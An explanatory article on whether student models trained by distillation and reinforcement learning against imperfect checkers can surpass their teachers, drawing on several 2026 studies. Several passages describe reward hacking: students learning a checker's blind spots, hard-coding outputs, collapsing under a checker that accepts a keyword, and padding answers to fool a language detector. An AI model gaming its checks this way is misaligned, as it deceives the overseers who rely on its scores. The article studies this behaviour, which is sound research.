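# Partially verifiable domains: how incomplete, slow or costly checking limits a student model's ability to overtake its teacher

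## Teachers, students and checkers

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce what a stronger model, the teacher, does. Developers use it to make small, cheap models out of large ones. It also lets a developer with less money or computing power pick up abilities that somebody else paid to create. Whether the student can become better than the teacher depends a good deal on whether there is a way to tell good work from bad without relying on the teacher. Much of the work that people want AI to do falls between sums, which can be checked exactly, and essays, whose readers disagree about quality. Examples include software with partial tests, mathematical proofs and science that needs experiments. Checks exist for this work, but they miss errors, come late or cost a lot.

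### Imitation and reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. $\pi_T(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the teacher answers task $x$ with $y$, and $\pi_S(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the student.

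In the plainest form of distillation, the developer collects the teacher's answers to many tasks and adjusts the student until it finds those answers likely. Given enough answers, this amounts to shrinking the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) = \sum_y \pi_T(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_S(y \mid x)}$$

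Training a student on a teacher's answers requires only the teacher's text, so a developer can use this method on a competitor's model through an ordinary account. The weakness is that the student practises only on the teacher's answers. When it later makes its own mistake halfway through a task, it ends up in a position that its training did not cover.

On-policy distillation deals with that (a "policy" is a model's way of choosing its next step). The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then makes the student more likely to choose tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and less likely to choose the others. This reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)$, the same divergence with the roles swapped, averaged over the student's attempts. The method requires the teacher's probabilities,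 which a developer has for its own models but often lacks for a competitor's.

Both divergences reach zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If a teacher solves 60 of 100 problems, a perfect imitator therefore also solves 60 and makes the same kinds of mistakes. Real students imitate imperfectly, and some have surpassed their teachers, but the objective does not reward them for it.

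The training objective in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not include a teacher. The student makes its own attempts, an automatic checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. A checker (papers usually say "verifier") is anything that gives such a verdict, such as a test suite, a grader model, a proof checker or an experiment. If $c(x,y)$ is 1 when the checker accepts attempt $y$ at task $x$ and 0 when it rejects it, training increases the student's average acceptance rate, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}[c(x,y)]$.

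Suppose the student finds a correct shortcut in one attempt out of fifty, and the teacher would almost never write it. On-policy distillation makes the shortcut rarer because the teacher assigns it a low probability, whereas RLVR makes it more common because the checker accepts it. But the student has to find the shortcut first. If all fifty attempts fail, their rewards don't indicate how to improve, which is one reason developers often distil first and apply RLVR afterwards.

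A grader model can also serve as the checker, and the grader may be the teacher itself. Whether this helps depends on the generation-verification gap, which is how much more reliably a model or person judges attempts than produces correct ones. One way to measure the gap is to have a model make ten attempts at each task and pick one by its own judgement. If a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time and the picked one 55%, the gap is 15 percentage points. A teacher with such a gap can train a student to outperform the teacher's own attempts, until the teacher's judgement also becomes unreliable.

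### Coverage, error, cost and delay

A task is partially verifiable when a check exists but falls short on at least one of four measures: coverage, error, cost or delay. Coverage is the share of what matters about an attempt that the checker examines. Error is how often the verdict is wrong, either because the checker accepts a wrong attempt (a false positive) or because it rejects a correct one (a false negative). Cost is the money, computing or expert time a verdict takes, and delay is how long the verdict takes to arrive. Coverage and error overlap, since a flaw in a part the checker doesn't examine produces a false positive.

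The effect of a checker's errors depends on their kind as well as their rate. An error is random when no feature of the attempt predicts it, and systematic when some feature does. Random crashes in a test suite add noise to the training signal, while a test suite that accepts any program with the expected outputs hard-coded can teach the student to hard-code outputs.

The table compares seven tasks on the four measures. Lean, which appears in one row, is a language for writing proofs that a program can check line by line.

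| Task | Coverage | Error | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sudoku | Complete | None | Almost nothing | Under a second |
| A short function with tests | The inputs that the tests try | Accepts functions that fail on other inputs | Almost nothing | Seconds |
| A repair to a large program | The behaviour that the test suite exercises | Accepts repairs that break something untested, rejects some sound ones | Moderate computing | Minutes, though some faults surface after months of use |
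| A proof written for human readers | The whole argument, if a reader works through every line | Readers miss gaps and sometimes distrust a sound step | An expert's hours | Hours to months |
| A proof in Lean | Every step, but not whether the formal statement means what its author intended | Close to none on the steps | Little computing, once somebody has written the proof in Lean | Seconds to minutes |
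| A protein-yield experiment | The yield, under the conditions tried | Measurement noise, failed runs | Materials and laboratory time | Hours to days |
| An essay | Whatever the reader attends to | Readers disagree, and polish sways them | A reader's time, and far more with fact-checking | Minutes to days |

These placements are rough, and preparation can shift them. A contest problem in mathematics becomes trivial to check once the grader has the answer key, and so does a short function once somebody has written enough tests. Such preparation tends to blur a distinction that Kim draws in *Rethinking verifiability*. Some tasks carry their own tests, so a model can check its work on a problem nobody has solved. Others can be checked only with privileged information, such as known answers to related problems. A student can train on the problems in an answer key, but it has no way to check its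 work on a new one. If the teacher wrote the key, the key also contains the teacher's mistakes.

### What counts as overtaking

A student overtakes its teacher when its true success rate on unseen tasks exceeds the teacher's at a stated budget, scored by a better check than the one used in training. Let $D$ be a collection of tasks absent from training, $B$ a budget of attempts, computing or time that applies to both models, and $c^*$ the better check. With $S_B(x)$ and $T_B(x)$ for what the student and the teacher hand in on task $x$ within that budget, the condition is

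$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[c^*(x, S_B(x)) = 1\big] \;>\; \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[c^*(x, T_B(x)) = 1\big].$$

Testing the student and teacher on unseen tasks rules out memorised answers, and giving them the same budget keeps the student from getting a hundred tries while the teacher gets one.

Published comparisons most easily skip the requirement for a better check than the training checker. An invented example shows the error that can result. Out of 100 new tasks, the teacher solves 70. The training checker accepts those 70 and 2 of the teacher's 30 failures, for a score of 72. The student, which was trained to pass this checker, solves 65 tasks. The checker accepts those 65 and 15 of the student's 35 failures, for a score of 80. The student therefore appears to lead by eight points when it actually trails by five. The checker inflates the student's score more because the student had every opportunity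 during training to find the checker's blind spots, and the teacher had none.

The score can also understate the student's ability. If the training checker compares answers with the teacher's own, the teacher scores 100 even if many of its answers are wrong, and the student loses a point each time it corrects one. So the training checker's score alone can't establish whether the student has overtaken the teacher, drawn level or fallen behind. Telling these apart requires a check that makes different errors, such as further tests the student has never seen, an expert's reading of the proof or a new run of the experiment. That check has limits too, so any claim that the student has overtaken the teacher depends on how reliable it is.

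### Verifier's law and the case against it

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed a general rule about which tasks AI will master. It builds on the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long search to solve but only a moment to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while a layperson can soon tell whether it works, though not whether the passwords are safe. Some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to do. Others are harder to check than to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it does people good would take years.

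Under what Wei calls verifier's law, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability here has five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions by quality rather than only pass or fail them. Wei explains the law by arguing that a neural network learns most when it can take many small training steps, each containing a lot of information.

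As evidence, Wei notes that nearly all the popular benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that failed those conditions would be unlikely to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Nor should "proportional" be taken literally, since nobody has measured the relationship. The direction of the rule is still plausible, and it fits Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions and keeps those that score well. One problem of the kind it handles is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. Only the best answer to that one problem matters, and the check is exact, so the score on the training checker is the result. Overtaking in the sense above concerns new tasks, where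 a score on the training checker is not itself the result.

Four of Wei's conditions concern delay, cost and error. Coverage is only implicit in the requirement that verdicts track quality. This makes a problem easy to miss, because a checker that tracks quality closely on a model's current attempts can track it badly after the model has trained against that checker for a month.

Some users of LessWrong, an online forum for debating AI alignment, have long doubted that checking is generally easier than doing. That popular intuition comes partly from the theory of computation, where NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are very hard to solve. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, and outside it checking can be harder than doing. For example, anybody can write a program that eventually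 halts, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, applied the objection to everyday work. The post sets out a disagreement with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects people to be able to delegate to AI much of the work of making AI safe. Wentworth gives examples in the discussion below the post. A reader of a paper on inflammation after skull surgery can look for signs of statistical trickery, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to settle whether its result is right. Someone who outsources part of an app gets back a large piece of code, and specifying what it should do precisely enough for a program to verify it may take as much work as writing it. If a hundred workers each build one component of an expensive product and the product fails, the worker who made one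 connector still cannot find out whether that connector was at fault.

A fair answer to the halting example is that people who commission a program can reject any that does not plainly halt, or ask for a proof that it does. Confirming a specific flaw is also much easier than certifying that there are none, since someone who reports a security hole can demonstrate it by breaking in. Another reply, under Wentworth's post, is that Wentworth argues against the claim that "verification is easy", while opponents need only the claim that "verification is easier than generation". For example, it is easier to find out that a chair is comfortable than to build one. Wentworth responds that comfort in the first five minutes is easy to check, but the sore neck comes hours later, and few people trace it to the desk. Buyers get the properties they can check, which seldom include all the ones that matter.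 For the safety of an AI system, a single necessary property that nobody can check is enough to block delegation.

Much of this disagreement is about how much checkers cover and how long they take. The two sides differ more on how often checking falls short in these ways than on whether it can. A student can overtake its teacher even if verification isn't easy in general, as long as the checker favours correct attempts over wrong ones on tasks the teacher fails. The checker must also keep doing so while training selects for whatever it accepts. This second condition makes Wentworth's worry more pressing for RLVR than for shopping, because a student gets a verdict on every attempt and can learn which faults the checker misses, while a chair maker may never learn which faults customers overlook.

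### Developers behind the frontier

Whether a student can overtake its teacher matters commercially and politically because developers behind the frontier train on the outputs of the models ahead of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. At the end of that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top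 Chinese lab of distilling models*. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations aim to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that the technique itself is legitimate and says that leading labs routinely distil their own models. Developers that only imitate should stay somewhat behind the models they copy, but if good enough checkers can carry a student past its teacher, access to a frontier model could help them eventually take the lead.

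The distance is easiest to measure for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached first, while the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4, and by this method it grows by a day every day until a stronger open model appears. The true distance is longer if labs reached these scores earlier with private models, as they may have. Reliance on imitation could explain these lags, but having less computing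 power could explain them equally well.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months on its own index of capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity. The gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train towards questions they have seen. If so, public scores overstate the ability of open models, much as a checker used in training overstates the ability of its student.

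## How far a student gets by learning from its teacher

A student scores best on a pure imitation objective when it matches its teacher, so with enough training it would end up doing so. Real training stops earlier, and the student can perform better partway through than it would after matching the teacher. In two cases from 2026, training brought students up to their teachers' level or past it, although neither training objective took into account whether the work was correct. The students did household chores in a simulator in one case and repaired software in the other.

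### Distillation overshoot

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, trained small models by on-policy distillation on ALFWorld, a text simulator of household chores. The model reads a description of its surroundings, types a command such as "go to microwave", reads the result and continues. One student was Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and its teacher was a 31-billion-parameter model from the same family. The student completed 16.5% of 274 test chores before training, and the teacher completed 68.9%. During training, the student's score rose to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7%.

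Zhong and colleagues call this distillation overshoot. A student from Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 11.6% to 86.1%, then fell to 80.7%, while its teacher scored 80.0%. Across several variants of on-policy distillation, scores rose and fell this way in 9 of 11 runs. But on ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments, the Gemma student never scored above 53.9% with ordinary distillation, while its teacher scored 61.1%.

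The peak figures slightly overstate the students' performance, because Zhong and colleagues used the test results to choose the best point in training. A developer who stopped at the first dip in training success would have got the same 82.8% with Gemma, but 79.8% with Qwen, just below the teacher's score.

The explanation starts from what the training step does. With $p$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's, it lowers the raw score of a token $v$ in proportion to $p(v) - q(v)$, and raises it when that difference is negative, whether or not the attempt succeeded. (These runs used the forward divergence, with the teacher's probabilities first. Runs with the reverse divergence also overshot and fell back.)

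Learning from the teacher has two effects, which Zhong and colleagues call repair and erosion. Repair raises the probability of moves that the student was missing, and erosion lowers the probability of moves that worked but that the teacher would seldom make. Both occurred in a chore where the Qwen student had to heat an apple and put it on a side table. Within 15 training updates, the probability of "go to microwave" rose from about 0.0001 to 0.87. Over the same updates, the probability of "heat apple", which the student already had right, fell from 0.82 to 0.58 because the teacher gave it only 0.076. The student still began to complete the chore, because the step it had been missing was going to the microwave.

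At their peaks, the two students completed 57.4% of the chores that their teachers usually failed, compared with 16.0% and 4.7% for the teachers themselves. They still completed more than 93% of the chores that their teachers usually got right. After the peak, the average probability of successful Qwen actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates. For each of the 25 chores that the Qwen student had solved at its peak but lost by the end, Zhong and colleagues tracked the action whose probability fell most. The teacher disfavoured that action in 92% of cases, and in 24 of the 25 its probability had halved by the time the student first failed the chore.

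That tracing starts from chores already known to be lost and looks back for an action to blame. Zhong and colleagues also ran a test that gives better evidence, removing the erosion to see whether the decline went away.

### A model with two decisions

A simplified model shows how imitation can carry a student past its teacher while the training loss falls the whole time. Suppose that a chore requires two correct decisions. The student gets them right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the teacher with $q_1$ and $q_2$, so their success rates are $p_1p_2$ and $q_1q_2$. Under imitation each of the student's probabilities moves towards the teacher's:

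$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \lambda_i\, p_i(1-p_i)(q_i-p_i)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ sets how fast decision $i$ changes. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ makes movement slow when the student is nearly certain either way.

Suppose the teacher gets each of two decisions right 83% of the time, so it succeeds 0.83 × 0.83, or 68.9%, of the time, as on the household chores. The student starts out strong on one decision (0.99) and weak on the other (0.10), so it succeeds 9.9% of the time. With $\lambda_1 = 0.025$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the weak decision climbs most of the way to 0.83 before the strong one has moved much. If the strong one had not moved at all, success would reach 0.99 × 0.83, or 82.2%. The actual peak in the model is 82.0%. After that, the student gains little more on the weak decision and keeps getting worse at the strong one, so its success rate falls back to 68.9%.

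Zhong and colleagues prove that if a student has one such strength and one such weakness and starts below its teacher overall, it must rise above the teacher and then fall back whenever $\lambda_2 q_2(1-q_2) > \lambda_1 q_1(1-q_1)$. Here the teacher is equally good at both decisions, so this condition means that the weakness changes faster than the strength. A student that starts out no better than the teacher at either decision can't overshoot in this model.

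The near match between 82.0% in the model and 82.8% in the experiment is not evidence for the model, because Zhong and colleagues chose the model's rates for illustration. The model also doesn't explain where the student's strengths come from. It assumes that the student has a strength from the start, but in the Gemma student, the successful actions that the teacher disfavoured had a median probability of only 0.002 before training. The student learned most of these actions during training, even though the teacher it was learning from disfavoured them.

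### Protecting what worked

Scores on different chores peak at different times, so stopping at the peak doesn't solve the problem. The Gemma student's score for examining objects under a lamp peaked at 74.2% after 15 updates and fell to 28.0% by the end. Its scores peaked after 25 updates for cleaning chores and after 30 for heating and cooling chores.

Zhong and colleagues instead changed the training step for individual actions. Their method, success-preserving on-policy distillation (SPOD), drops the teacher's correction for an action if the episode succeeded and the teacher gives that action a lower probability than the student does. It then raises the student's probability for that action whenever it falls below one half. Every other action gets the teacher's correction. The only extra information SPOD needs is whether each episode succeeded.

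With SPOD, the Gemma student finished at 88.9% and the Qwen student at 91.0%, both above the highest point of ordinary distillation. Most of Gemma's gain came from dropping the correction, which alone raised its score from 73.7% to 87.0%. Across two model families and three simulators, all six students finished above their teachers, by 0.6 to 20 points. Zhong and colleagues also trained the Qwen student without a teacher, using GRPO, a common form of RLVR, on the same success signal. It reached 85.2% on the chores, above the teacher's 80.0%, so the success signal alone was enough to pass this teacher. Adding the teacher's corrections took the student further with about a quarter of the computing.

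These simulators record the exact state of their worlds, so they report success without error. No better check is needed, and these students did overtake their teachers. Most tasks don't provide such a reliable signal of success, and Zhong and colleagues note that their method assumes one.

If a checker accepts a failed episode, SPOD would preserve the student's mistakes, because it switches off the teacher's correction at the actions where the teacher disagreed with the student. Ordinary distillation would have gradually removed those mistakes, along with the student's good habits.

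How much this matters depends on the kind of error, and a small extension of the arithmetic that Zhong and colleagues use for a single decision shows why. Suppose that the student chooses between a right and a wrong action, that the teacher picks the wrong one with probability $q$, and that the checker accepts a wrong attempt with probability $\varepsilon$. As long as the result is below one half, the student's probability of the wrong action settles at

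$$p = \frac{q}{1-\varepsilon(1-q)}$$

Suppose the teacher makes a certain mistake 1% of the time. If the checker accepts a random 5% of wrong attempts, the student makes the mistake about 1.05% of the time, and if it accepts a random half, about 2%. But if the checker accepts this mistake every time, the pull toward the teacher is too weak to keep the mistake rare, and the student settles at making it 50% of the time. Two checkers that each accept 5% of wrong attempts overall can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on whether they accept mistakes at random or always accept the same ones. The exact numbers would differ in a real network, where training on one action also changes others.

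### Learning from untested repairs

The second case used no success signal. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI built a coding agent, a model that reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps. Developers who train such an agent on a teacher's repairs usually keep only the repairs that pass tests, which requires a working test suite for every codebase. Shen and colleagues wanted a method that works on any codebase, including private ones with few tests.

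Their main teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, and their student was Qwen 3-32B. The student learned by plain imitation of recorded sessions, called rollouts, which the teacher produced in pairs:

1. The teacher gets a randomly chosen function from a codebase and a vague hint that something is wrong with it, drawn from a list of 51 kinds of bug. It explores the code and makes a change, $P_1$.
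2. The teacher reads the record of this session and writes a description of the change, in the form of a request to a programmer.
3. In a fresh session, the teacher gets only the description and tries to make the change again. The result is $P_2$.
4. A program compares the two changes line by line.

The comparison gives a score called line-level recall:

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

If the first change has 20 lines and the second contains 12 of them, $r$ is 0.6. Shen and colleagues call a session "hard-verified" when $r = 1$ and "soft-verified" when $r$ lies between 0 and 1.

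The formula measures whether the teacher made the same change twice, not whether the change is correct, so "verified" overstates it. A bad change scores 1 if the teacher makes it twice, and a sound repair can score 0 if it is written differently. Shen and colleagues report a very high correlation between line overlap and passed tests over 1,036 benchmark evaluations, but each evaluation averages over hundreds of tasks. The correlation therefore establishes that better agents overlap more with the reference repairs, not that overlap can be used to separate good individual repairs from bad ones, especially when the reference is the teacher's own untested change.

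For this student, though, the quality of the check seemed to make little difference. Shen and colleagues trained students on up to 7,400 sessions each, using sessions that met thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. They tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair requests from public Python projects, with the projects' own tests as an imperfect check. Students trained on the same number of sessions scored about the same regardless of the threshold. Training on recordings of the first sessions, which have no reference to match, worked about as well.

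The result rules out a large benefit from stricter checking but not a modest one. Shen and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and the settings differed by up to 2.9 points. Their statistical test gave a p-value of 0.066, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

### Why a weak check can be enough below the teacher

Shen and colleagues suggest that a student at this stage mostly learns how to find its way around a codebase and turn a request into an edit. A session that ends in a wrong repair demonstrates those skills too. Another of their experiments fits this idea. They deleted the teacher's written reasoning from 4,200 sessions and kept only its commands, and the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%. The untrained Qwen 3-32B scores 24.4%, so without the reasoning the training achieved nothing. (Some of the damage may come from teaching a model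 that normally reasons to skip it.)

If a teacher solves each task half the time, a student that perfectly copies all of its attempts also reaches 50%. Out of 100 attempts, a checker that accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones would accept 45 right and 30 wrong. A student that perfectly copies only the accepted attempts would then reach 60%. With an exact checker, it would reach 100%.

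For a student that solves 25% of tasks, all three collections are much better than its own work, and the hard part is learning to copy them. A student already at 50% has nothing to gain from the unchecked collection. Any further progress comes from the checker's ability to tell right attempts from wrong ones. Real filters achieve less than this arithmetic suggests because they mostly discard attempts at hard tasks, so the student practises on easier ones.

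In the threshold experiment, the students reached about 44%, still below the teacher's 50.5%. Shen and colleagues think that verified code may become necessary once a student has learned the basic skills, but they lacked the computing power to test this. Their result is therefore useful to developers who want to catch up with a teacher cheaply, but it provides little evidence about how to overtake one.

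### Matching the teacher on Django

The same project did produce one student that matched its teacher. Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 sessions from the code of Django, a popular framework for building websites, and trained a student on those alone, at a cost of about $1,300. The student solved 52.2% of the 231 Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the teacher solved 51.2%, when both could hold about 32,000 tokens of text at once.

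A specialist might well beat a generalist here. The student has absorbed Django's structure into its parameters, whereas the teacher has to read the relevant files during each task and fit them into limited space. Even 16,000 sessions of general coding data from other codebases weren't enough for the student to match the teacher on Django.

But one point is within the noise, and Shen and colleagues rate their confidence in the match as low. They filtered the Django sessions in three ways, and the resulting students scored 49.9%, 50.1% and 52.2% on the benchmark tasks. The headline result is the best of the three. With twice as much room for text, the teacher led 58.6% to 56.6%, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the student being trained only at the shorter length. Of two similar students for other codebases, one finished slightly ahead of the teacher at the shorter length and the other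 6 points behind, and both trailed at the longer one. So the Django student matched its teacher at the length used in its training, which is useful to someone who maintains Django but falls short of overtaking the teacher.

### How firm the ceiling is

Most students that only imitate stay below their teachers. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) covers on-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B to students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, with no reward for right answers. In all 27 combinations of training route, student size and mathematics benchmark, the student's accuracy in a single attempt ended below the teacher's.

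The student's single-attempt score also stayed below its own limit, the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. On a set of American contest problems, the largest student in its long-reasoning mode initially solved 54.8% in a single attempt and 92.5% at least once in 48 attempts. Distillation raised its single-attempt score to 72.8%, while the teacher scored 96.0%. The student mostly became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, and at most an eighth of the gain came from problems it had never solved.

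This second limit is less strict than it sounds. Few models could do as well on a typical attempt as on their best of 48, so it is not very surprising that the students stay below that figure. The largest student also learned something new on the hardest benchmark, where the share of problems it solved at least once in 48 attempts rose from 40% to 70%.

The smallest students also had trouble stopping. When they reasoned at length, they often continued until they hit the length limit, sometimes after writing down the correct value early on. The teacher's probabilities didn't help, because in a typical runaway attempt the teacher never gave the signal to stop reasoning a probability above about one in ten million. A teacher's corrections are only as good as its predictions in the situations the student reaches, and a weak student reaches situations where even a strong teacher's predictions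 provide little useful guidance. An answer checker would at least have given no reward to an attempt with no answer.

It is unclear why the household students passed their teachers and the mathematics students didn't. Perhaps the larger mathematics model was better at nearly everything, so the small ones had no separate strengths to combine with its corrections. The Gemma teacher, by contrast, completed only 35.6% of the cleaning chores, which left its student plenty of room to do better. The mathematics students may also have passed their teacher briefly between tests, which came every 20 updates. The Qwen household student peaked after 15.

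Adding a checker can improve a student that learns from its teacher, though not always enough for it to overtake the teacher. Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, used an answer checker to set the credit for each attempt and the teacher's probabilities to divide it among the attempt's tokens. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 34.6% with the teacher alone, 35.8% with the checker alone and 37.6% with both. A version in which the teacher also learned from the student's attempts reached 38.6%, still below the original teacher's 44.0%.

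Longer training might close such a gap, because imitation and reward improve a student at different speeds. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), students that imitated a teacher improved quickly, then levelled off or got worse, while students trained on rewards improved more slowly but for longer. Adding the two objectives together didn't combine their advantages, and students trained that way got worse late in training.

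Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) separate imitation from reward more cleanly in *SMOPD*. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter chat model to be both helpful and harmless, two aims that can conflict. Two reward models, which are trained to score answers, rated the model's answers on these aims. The researchers first trained two teachers from the same starting model, one with more weight on helpfulness and one with more on harmlessness. A student then imitated an equal mixture of the two, with or without an added term for the rewards.

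| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the rewards, no teachers | 4.990 | 6.006 | 5.498 |
| Helpful teacher | 5.153 | 5.848 | 5.500 |
| Harmless teacher | 4.865 | 6.179 | 5.522 |
| Student, imitation only | 5.011 | 6.077 | 5.544 |
| Student, imitation and rewards | 5.099 | 6.178 | 5.639 |

The student trained only to imitate scored about as expected from a mixture of its two teachers. Its helpfulness matched their midpoint (5.009), and its harmlessness was slightly above the midpoint (6.014). With the reward term, the student nearly equalled the better teacher on each aim. That term can still favour one answer over another after the student has matched the mixture.

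The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the reward models used to train the student also scored it. Some of the extra tenth of a point may come from better behaviour, and some from a closer fit to what the reward models score highly. Telling the two apart would require scoring the student with a different judge.

### The teacher as grader

A teacher can also grade answers that the student writes, so the student can earn credit for an answer the teacher would never have written. This method needs only the teacher's verdicts, which a developer can collect through an ordinary account. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had given Claude grading tasks with set criteria, which made Claude serve as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

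A student that learns from its teacher's grades inherits different faults from one that imitates its teacher's work. Suppose a teacher fails to handle empty files in 5% of its programs. A perfect imitator will fail at the same rate. But if the teacher never detects this omission when grading, a student trained on its grades isn't penalized for it, and nothing keeps the rate at 5%. If the omission makes programs shorter, or leaves less room for errors that the teacher does detect, training will make it more common, possibly until every program has it, while the teacher's grades keep rising.

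The teacher's grading is also likely to be least reliable on the tasks that a student must solve to get clearly ahead, because the teacher fails those tasks itself. If it only compares the student's answers with its own, it will mark correct answers wrong. A teacher that reads the attempt and looks for specific faults can do better, since a model that couldn't have found a proof may still spot a division by zero in an attempted one.

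The generation-verification gap that matters for overtaking a teacher is the gap on tasks the teacher fails, and average grading accuracy can hide weak grading on those tasks. Suppose a teacher can solve 60 of 100 tasks and grades a student's attempts at all 100 with 90% accuracy. It could be right 98% of the time on the 60 tasks it can solve and 78% of the time on the other 40. If 78% of the student's attempts at those 40 are wrong, a grader that rejected every attempt would also be right 78% of the time, and the student would learn nothing from it on those tasks.

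Asking the grader several times and taking a majority vote reduces random errors but doesn't fix blind spots. A second grader helps only if it has different blind spots, and two models that learned from similar data may well have the same ones. A developer who grades with a competitor's model can't inspect or retrain it, so the developer has to find its blind spots by using another method to check a sample of the answers it accepted.

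## Arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker

A checker's blind spots are hard to study in real training, because a developer who knew the right verdict on every attempt would use it as the reward. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, therefore chose a task that a program can check exactly and made the program faulty on purpose. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The faulty checker supplied the rewards, while an exact one recorded how many answers were correct.

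### The planted errors

The students were two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. They had no teacher, so the experiment isolates the checker's effect on learning. At each of 500 training steps, a student made four attempts at each of 64 new sums. Training then raised the probability of attempts whose reward was above the average for that sum and lowered the probability of those below it.

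Some of the planted errors were random, with the checker reversing its verdict on a fixed share of the right answers or of the wrong ones. The others were systematic. One checker rejected right answers that contained the symbol for opening a displayed formula, and another rejected right answers that lacked it. Another accepted wrong answers close enough to the true value. The last kind accepted any answer containing a particular word. Egashira and colleagues then gave each trained student 500 further sums, with 16 attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were correct.

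| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with the formula symbol | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers without it | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
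| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three patterns. In a delay, the student learns more slowly than with an exact checker but ends up at a similar level. In a plateau, it improves and then stalls well below that level. In a collapse, it gets worse. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, while systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapses. The same patterns appeared with other random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

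The 85.6% and the 0.6% are the final scores of two separate runs. The "python" student started at about 20% and fell to 0.6%. "Delay" may also be too mild a word for some of the rows. OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected a random half of its right answers, and nobody knows whether more training would have closed the gap. Some of the improvement under the exact checker came from answering more consistently. The untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% when it sampled its words less randomly, and at the original setting it solved 86.2% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts.

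False negatives did little lasting harm because a student can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo padded its answers with repetitive English words until the language detector stopped classifying them as English.

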